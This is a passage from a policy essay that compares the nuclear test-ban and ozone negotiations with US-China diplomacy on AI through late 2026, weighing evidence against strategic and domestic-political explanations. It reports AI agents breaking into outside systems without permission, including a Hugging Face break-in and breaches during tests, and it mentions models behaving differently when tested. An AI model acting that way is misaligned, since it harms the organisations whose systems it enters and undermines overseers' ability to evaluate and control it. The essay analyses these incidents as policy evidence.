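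The negotiators also had trouble with their measure. In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75 on the seismic scale, and the Soviets accepted that threshold if both sides also stopped smaller tests for a time. American experts converted magnitude m into explosive yield Y, in kilotons, with the formula

m = 3.9 + ⅔ × log₁₀ Y

Under an earlier formula, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to an explosion of about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave a different formula for each test site, because the rock at a site affects how strongly an explosion shakes the ground.

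| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American estimate in 1960: m = 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀ Y | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, later data: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y | About 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet site, later data: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y | 2.5 kilotons |

The limit looked equal but would have been about four times as strict for the Soviet Union, and neither government knew it.

The main obstacle was the number of inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered three. Better earthquake records then suggested that only 10 to 15 events a year above magnitude 4.75 would remain unexplained in the Soviet Union. By the end of 1962 the United States was asking for eight to ten inspections, while Khrushchev would accept only two or three. Evidence had probably helped to narrow the gap but couldn't close it. If a secret test was one of 15 unexplained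 events and inspectors chose at random, three inspections would give them a one in five chance of visiting the right place, and ten would give them a two in three chance. Seismologists can't determine which chance is good enough, because that depends on how much harm a secret test would do and how much a government minds foreign inspectors on its territory.

The sides also distrusted each other over the control posts. A British minister told Parliament that Soviet proposals would exclude citizens of neutral countries from the staff (Hansard, 1959).

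In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, fallout had increased after a record number of tests, and the Americans had less need for very large warheads. President Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban. The treaty required no inspections, because each side could watch for the banned tests with its own instruments. The American military supported it on condition that extensive underground testing continued. Fallout dropped sharply, but six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

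### What better seismology achieved

Seismologists solved much of the technical problem soon after the treaty. They found that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake sends much stronger waves along the surface. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. If weak evidence had been the main obstacle, a complete ban should have followed around 1970, but it took until 1996. The nuclear powers apparently wanted to keep testing, and uncertainty about detection had made testing easier to defend.

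The scientific work continued anyway. A standing Group of Scientific Experts, which traced its origin to a decision of July 1976, was still meeting in Geneva in 1991, according to its report that year to the Conference on Disarmament. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) describes three worldwide trials, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995, in which the group practised exchanging and processing seismic data. The end of the Cold War gave governments a political opening to negotiate, and the negotiators of 1994 to 1996 relied heavily on the group's results. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3.

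The group's work couldn't make governments want a ban, but it probably saved them years of argument once they did. The monitoring network has also worked well, detecting the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and some had not done so when Ringdal and colleagues finished their book in late 2021. The American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

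The treaty also leaves each member state to judge for itself, from the shared data, whether a suspicious event was a violation.

### Ozone

People often cite the ozone treaty as proof that governments will act together once scientists show them a danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but most European countries did much less.

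| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which promises research and cooperation but no cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists publish the discovery that ozone over Antarctica has been falling steeply each spring |
| August–September 1987 | Aircraft fly into the hole to find its cause |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which is to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century |
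| March 1988 | The international Ozone Trends Panel reports that ozone has also fallen over the Northern Hemisphere, and blames CFCs for most of the Antarctic loss |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000 |

The hole therefore can't have been a reason for the Vienna Convention, and it was only part of the reason for the Montreal Protocol. When governments signed the protocol, they knew that the hole existed but not what caused it. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected air currents or the solar cycle. The negotiators chose not to base the treaty on the hole, and the first aircraft results came out two weeks after the signing. Nobody had yet shown convincingly that ozone was thinning over populated regions. Governments agreed to large cuts because of a well-supported theory, computer models, and the alarming but not fully explained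 hole.

Proof had a clearer effect after the signing. In early March 1988 the head of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told American senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. The Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Britain, which had resisted strong controls, hosted a conference in 1989 to win support for stronger ones.

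Haas used this case to support his theory of expert influence. In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, another article in the 1992 special issue, he argued that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials at American agencies and the UN's environment programme persuaded the American government to press for strict controls, and that it then put pressure on other governments. This explains why the United States pushed for more than most producers wanted, but it explains less well why Britain, whose own scientists had discovered the hole, resisted for so long.

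In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin argued that Haas gave too much credit to agreement among scientists. In her account, the same findings could support several policies, and "knowledge brokers", mostly officials who translated the science for politicians, decided how governments saw the findings. For example, American officials emphasized how much chlorine would build up in the atmosphere rather than uncertain predictions of ozone loss. CFCs last for decades, so just stopping the chlorine from increasing would have required a cut of about 85%. She also argued that the hole made caution more persuasive, even though negotiators had formally set the hole aside. Her account fits the order of events better than the popular story does, although it is hard to measure how much the presentation of the facts changed the result.

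The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a simpler explanation. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he argued that the United States supported the protocol because it expected large gains. American estimates put the country's benefits, mainly from preventing skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion over many decades and its costs at $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been well over $1 trillion. The United States was therefore better off restricting the chemicals whatever others did, so it never faced a prisoner's dilemma. President Reagan's economic advisers had also found before the signing that the benefits outweighed the costs, which helped overcome opposition within his administration.

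Substitutes kept the cost of restricting CFCs low. DuPont had studied alternatives in the 1970s and said in 1986 that it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs were a small part of its business, and a worldwide ban would also restrict its competitors. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans wanted the treaty because their companies were ahead in developing substitutes. There is some truth in this, but the companies invested partly because they expected regulation, so the politics also helped produce the substitutes.

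Sunstein's explanation also depends on the work that Haas described. Without scientists who linked CFCs to ozone loss and ozone loss to cancer, governments would have had no known benefits to weigh against the costs. But if cutting CFCs had cost a hundred times as much, governments might have argued over the same science for decades. Most plausibly, scientists showed governments what they stood to lose, and cheap substitutes made it easy to act before the proof was complete.

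Countries still disagreed about how to share the costs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFCs in spray cans, which they had largely done already. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which would have cost it little because its factories had room to grow. Each side proposed the rule that would mainly burden the other. They reached agreement partly by cutting total use and letting each country choose where to make the cuts. Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

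### Conditions for agreement, and how AI compares

Where the three disputes ended in real limits, the parties gave up little. CFC producers could sell substitutes, and the nuclear powers could move their tests underground. Limits on advanced AI would require the United States and China to give up much more, though some limits, such as refusing to help people make pathogens, still require little sacrifice. The ozone case also suggests that a safer way to get most of AI's benefits might do more to bring about an agreement than a better estimate of the danger. The equivalent of a CFC substitute would be an AI system nearly as useful as competing systems and much easier to control.

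Other countries could also check whether a state was keeping its promise. Atmospheric nuclear tests were hard to hide, and relatively few companies made CFCs. Even secret CFC production leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Later work traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Other countries can't detect the work inside an AI data centre in this way, because it leaves no such trace.

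Finally, it helps if everyone measures the harm in the same way. The Montreal Protocol weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. The most common CFCs counted as 1 per kilogram, and CFC-113, a solvent important to Japan's electronics industry, counted as 0.8. A country could therefore keep more of one CFC if it cut more of another, and its total could still be compared with other countries' totals. The beef dispute had no shared standard, since Europe wanted no added hormones and the United States accepted residues it considered safe.

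| | Was restraint cheap? | Could others check it? | Was there a shared measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone-free beef under the 2009 deal | Yes, for exporters who could supply it | Yes, through certification | No, and the deal avoided the question |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Fairly, because underground tests could continue | Yes | Largely, since radioactive fallout was measurable |
| Nuclear tests underground | No, for states developing new warheads | Disputed in 1963, mostly yes by 1970 | Yes, but it was misleading |
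| CFCs | Yes, once substitutes were in sight | Mostly | Yes |
| Advanced AI | Not for the leading states | Only partly | No |

Computing power is the closest thing to a common measure for AI, but two systems trained with the same amount may differ greatly in what they can do, just as two explosions of the same seismic magnitude differed in yield. A computing limit that looks equal could therefore be much stricter for one country than for another, and governments might not find out until years after they had signed.

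Governments could start, as they did in 1963, with the parts of the problem that they can limit with little sacrifice and check easily. For AI, this might mean addressing pathogens first and the race for more capable systems later, if at all. But the easier agreement could remove the pressure to reach the harder one. After fallout declined, the public had less reason to worry about nuclear tests, and the arms race continued with underground testing for another thirty years.

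Three cases can't prove that these conditions are necessary or sufficient, especially when people knew how the cases had turned out before looking for conditions. CFC controls met all three, so that case can't show which one mattered most. Underground testing is more informative. Detection had improved greatly by 1970, but the nuclear powers still wanted to test and no ban followed, which suggests that being able to check a promise isn't enough. The choice of cases may also make evidence look weaker than it is, because a dispute that a good study settles in a few months rarely becomes famous enough for anyone to write its history.

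## American and Chinese positions since 2023 as a test

Unlike those three disputes, the dispute over AI is still going on, but two events since 2023 allow a similar comparison. In January 2025 the American government changed while research on AI risk continued, which gives some indication of how much a change of government matters. The summer of 2026 is a better test of the effect of new evidence, because AI agents caused real incidents while the American and Chinese presidents stayed in office and the United States kept its lead.

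### What each government did

| Date | State of the evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, summit at Bletchley Park | ChatGPT was a year old, and the case for severe risks was mostly theoretical | Signed a declaration warning of serious, even catastrophic, harm | Signed it |
| November 2024, Biden and Xi meet in Lima | No public case of AI taking part in a decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed that humans must control that decision | Agreed |
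| January 2025, first International AI Safety Report | Good evidence of some harms, such as fraud, but experts disagreed about loss of control | Backed it under Biden | Backed it |
| February 2025, Paris summit | The same, plus stronger models from both countries | Refused to sign the declaration | Signed it |
| February 2026, second International AI Safety Report | Stronger evidence for several risks, and signs that models behave differently when tested | Declined to back it | Backed it |
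| September 2026, Trump and Xi meet in Washington | AI agents had entered outside systems without permission | Agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel | Agreed |
| November 2026, Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The same | Tightened chip controls, then announced "joint guardrails" | Called for coordination on safety and threatened to retaliate over chips |

China supported every text in the table. This doesn't help much in choosing between explanations, because China had the same leader, the same official values and the same place behind the United States throughout. The American position changed, so it is more informative.

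American policy on selling AI chips to China changed much less. The Biden administration tightened its controls on these sales on 17 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, and again on 2 December 2024, about two weeks after the meeting in Lima. The Trump administration tightened them on 16 November 2026, three days before Shenzhen. Presidents of both parties were willing to join China in a statement about the dangers of AI within weeks of trying to slow China's AI industry.

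### The change of administration

The first International AI Safety Report came out nine days after Trump took office, but its experts had finished writing it in December, so American support for it came from Biden's government. Two weeks after its release, about 60 countries signed a declaration in Paris in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

In February 2026 the United States also declined to back the second report, which about 30 countries and international bodies supported. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which the 2025 edition had named, gave no reason. The refusal was more likely part of a general retreat from international bodies than an objection to the findings. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health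 Organization the month before, and nine days after declining to back the report it voted against the UN's AI panel, which had made no findings.

The evidence did change around the time of the American reversal. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note to the first report saying that progress might stay fast or even speed up. On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best one OpenAI had on sale. The o3 results were a reason for more caution, but the DeepSeek model could have had the opposite effect in Washington, since a country whose lead is shrinking has more to lose from restraint.

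Neither o3 nor the DeepSeek model can have caused the reversal, though. In July 2024, five months before o3 and six months before the DeepSeek model, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump did so on his first day in office.

Domestic politics explains the American reversal best. Strategic interest could explain why a leading state avoids common rules, but the United States was also leading in 2023, when it signed the Bletchley declaration. Weak evidence is a poor explanation, because the American government moved further from the other countries as the evidence grew. Evidence about loss of control was still weak in early 2026, but it was stronger than it had been in 2023.

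Britain changed government too. In July 2024 Labour replaced the Conservatives, who had hosted the Bletchley summit. The new government refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, but it kept backing the International AI Safety Report, including the edition that the United States rejected. So a change of party doesn't always change AI policy. It probably does so only where the parties disagree about AI, as they did in the United States but largely didn't in Britain.

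The United States and Britain also gave different public reasons for refusing to sign the declaration in Paris. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the declaration wasn't clear enough about global governance and didn't deal properly with the hard questions about national security. Britain may also have wanted to please Washington, though the prime minister's spokesman said he wasn't aware of the American reasons. In either case, a refusal to sign doesn't show whether a government accepts the science.

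### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside systems without permission. The best-known case was the break-in at Hugging Face. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government portal in June. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

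These incidents are probably the best test so far of whether evidence can change the two governments' positions. They were public, they concerned loss of control, where evidence had been weakest, and they didn't change who was ahead in the race. If a lack of evidence had been the main obstacle, we would expect both governments to have moved towards restraint, mainly on loss of control.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI and said this would need cooperation between the United States and China. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media said Amodei was spreading fear to help the United States. Each side saw the same warning as a trick to help the other, and they can't both have been right. Amodei had also argued that China must not become the dominant AI power, which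 made the Chinese accusation easier to believe.

The incidents probably didn't prompt the talks between the two governments either. Reuters first reported the plan for talks on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). OpenAI had worked out only the day before that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's disclosure was still nine days away. Governments rarely arrange official talks that quickly. AI had also been a subject of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expresses more doubt about how useful the new channels would be.

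Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators attributed the talks to Washington's fear of losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also predicted that the United States would further tighten its controls on Chinese AI, as it did in November. Their correct prediction gives some support to the explanation from strategic interest. But the tightening may also have had a domestic cause. It came after a scandal over alleged Chinese spying led the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to resign, and *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) links the American effort to close loopholes to his departure.

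### The September agreement

The two governments had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. The first round of the new dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The American side proposed an alert system in that round for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Because the same officials negotiate tariffs, either government could easily make its cooperation on AI depend on a trade concession.

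After the presidents met, each government published its own short text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text announced an "AI Dialogue" and the same channel. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that both presidents had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese government wrote "in November".

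Neither government said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The channel closely matches the incidents, which suggests that the incidents influenced what the two governments talked about. But a government could want the channel without believing that AI might escape human control. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank by mistake, Beijing might take this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A quick message could prevent that, which would benefit both governments.

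### Shenzhen and the statements that followed

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, before leaving for China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", the purpose the bank example illustrates. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

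Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in foreign data centres, where the companies had been renting computing power. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met.

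In its account of the meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry called for coordination against AI safety risks and for human control of the technology. It also reported that Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account described no particular safety mechanism. Most of the more specific claims came from American officials afterwards.

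| Subject | In an official text | What officials said separately | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Yes, from both governments in September | Bessent expected it to cover testing before release | An agreed programme |
| Incident channel | Yes, from both governments in September | Bessent called it a direct way to alert each other | A definition of an incident and a duty to report one |
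| Human control of AI in general | Yes, in the Chinese account of Shenzhen | China's embassy in Washington repeated it | Any account of what it would require |
| Human involvement in military decisions | No | Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed on it | The decisions it covers and a way to check |
| "Joint guardrails" | No | Trump announced them on 20 November | Everything except the name |

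The military understanding could be important, but it is the hardest to assess. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement released after the talks included it. Bessent also described it in two ways in a single interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would require a person to be involved whenever an AI system chose a target, while the second might let a commander approve a campaign and leave the choice of thousands of targets to the system.

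Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question and compares the understanding with the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024. The earlier agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in their official summaries. It also required little of either side, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. A wider rule would require them to give up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, and an officer who has to approve every decision would slow it down. That loss of speed may be why no text exists, or the two sides may not have finished drafting one.

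Trump's "joint guardrails" were a clearer change of position. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to protect the American lead. On 19 November he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable AI rules for safety, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. The next day he told reporters that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

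He gave that interview on the same day that, in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if his objection is to who makes the rules. In a deal with Xi, Trump can veto every word, which he couldn't do with rules made by a UN body. His government still disagrees with most others about who should make the rules, and the incidents didn't change that.

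### Early December

UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. But on 3 December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying South China Morning Post reporting, still called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. Bessent and He Lifeng didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen either.

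The people in that headline are senior advisers and researchers, not China's leaders, but their arguments deserve attention because they accept much of Amodei's account of the facts. At a forum in Hong Kong, the panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with AI systems that help build their successors. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, nevertheless said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, and incident reporting to be compulsory.

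They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much danger to accept for faster progress, and about who gains from a pause. More incidents might change Gao's position, since he has named the kind of system he would restrict. It is harder to say what would persuade someone who thinks, as Gong complained, that the people asking for a slowdown have "vested interests".

The two presidents should next meet in Miami, where the G20 group of large economies holds its summit on 14 and 15 December, as enikos.gr's *G20* reported on 4 December. Rules for all G20 members are unlikely, because the United States is the host and has asked the group not to govern AI. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the summit's agenda. The presidents could still put their guardrails in writing, but their trade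 truce expires on 10 January 2027 and may take up much of their time.

### Whether the incidents changed minds

The four explanations predicted different things at each step. Only some of the predictions came true.

| Event | Evidence | Strategic interest | Domestic politics | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Lima | Little agreement while evidence is thin: failed | Rivals sign only what costs them nothing: held | American policy follows Biden's priorities: held | China and the West describe the dangers separately: failed |
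| American refusals, 2025–26 | More support as evidence grows: failed | The leader avoids common rules: held, but it led in 2023 too | Policy changes with the party in power: held | No change within two or three years: failed |
| Britain in Paris and after | Support for the scientific report continues: held | A country with few leading AI companies asks for rules: failed in Paris | A new party changes course: failed on the report | Britain sides with other democracies: failed in Paris, where EU countries signed |
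| September agreement | Both act on the danger they have just seen: held in part | Neither gives up any capability: held | Leaders act after pressure at home: possible in Washington, unclear in Beijing | Positions change slowly: failed |
| Chip controls of November | No clear prediction | Rivalry continues whatever the science: held | The government reacts to the Nvidia scandal: held | No clear prediction |
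| Shenzhen | Firmer commitments than in September: held only in what officials said | No costly commitments: held | Trump responds to voters' worries: possible | Each government stresses different dangers: failed on human control |

Strategic interest predicts the two governments' positions best, but this comparison overstates its success. The prediction that states will avoid burdensome commitments easily comes true when most international declarations impose no burden. Strategic interest also doesn't predict which of those declarations a government will sign, and domestic politics did better on that question. Anyone who writes such predictions after the event can also choose versions that came true.

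The main reason to think the incidents changed minds is that Trump announced guardrails in November after being reluctant in September. He still held the same office, faced the same rival and claimed a lead. His change of tone is roughly what one would expect from someone who had become more worried about the technology.

But in those two months, Trump's party lost ground in the midterm elections, in which voters of both parties showed their opposition to the unlimited growth of data centres. WGCU also reports that a growing number of technology failures had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He may have been responding to voters, to the failures or to the incidents, since all three gave him reason to do the same thing. He also announced the guardrails straight after a trip that had produced few other results, which gave him good reason to make an agreement sound bigger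 than it was.

The rival explanation is that both governments took only steps that did not reduce their capabilities. This fits everything they have put in writing, since they have not agreed to slow any project, limit computing power or let foreigners inspect a model. Washington tightened the chip controls in the same week. China also had reasons to be friendly that have little to do with AI safety. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing badly needs to stop the escalation of export controls and sees Trump as its best hope. Promising to cooperate on AI safety is a way to keep him friendly without giving up much.

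These two readings can both be true. A government may become more worried about AI and still think the risk is too low for restraint to be in its interest, as in the race described earlier. It would then take the precautions that require no sacrifice and keep building, so such precautions are poor evidence about what officials believe. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the incidents changed officials' minds. She would expect an incident channel 90% of the time if they did and 70% of the time if they didn't, so the creation of one should raise her estimate only to 56%. Suppose she would expect a step that requires real sacrifice, such as a joint limit on training, 30% of the time if minds had changed and 5% of the time if they hadn't. That step would raise her estimate from 50% to 86%.

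Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said that this had been a real competitive disadvantage. These companies had seen the incidents most directly, so the reported slowdown is some evidence that seeing such incidents changes minds. It isn't conclusive, because a company whose agents have broken into other people's systems also has lawsuits and regulators to think about. Foreign governments also can't easily check how much the companies slowed down.

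The incident channel may soon provide a better test. If either government used it to report an escape that nobody outside the laboratory had noticed, despite the reasons for secrecy described earlier, that would show more concern than either has shown yet.
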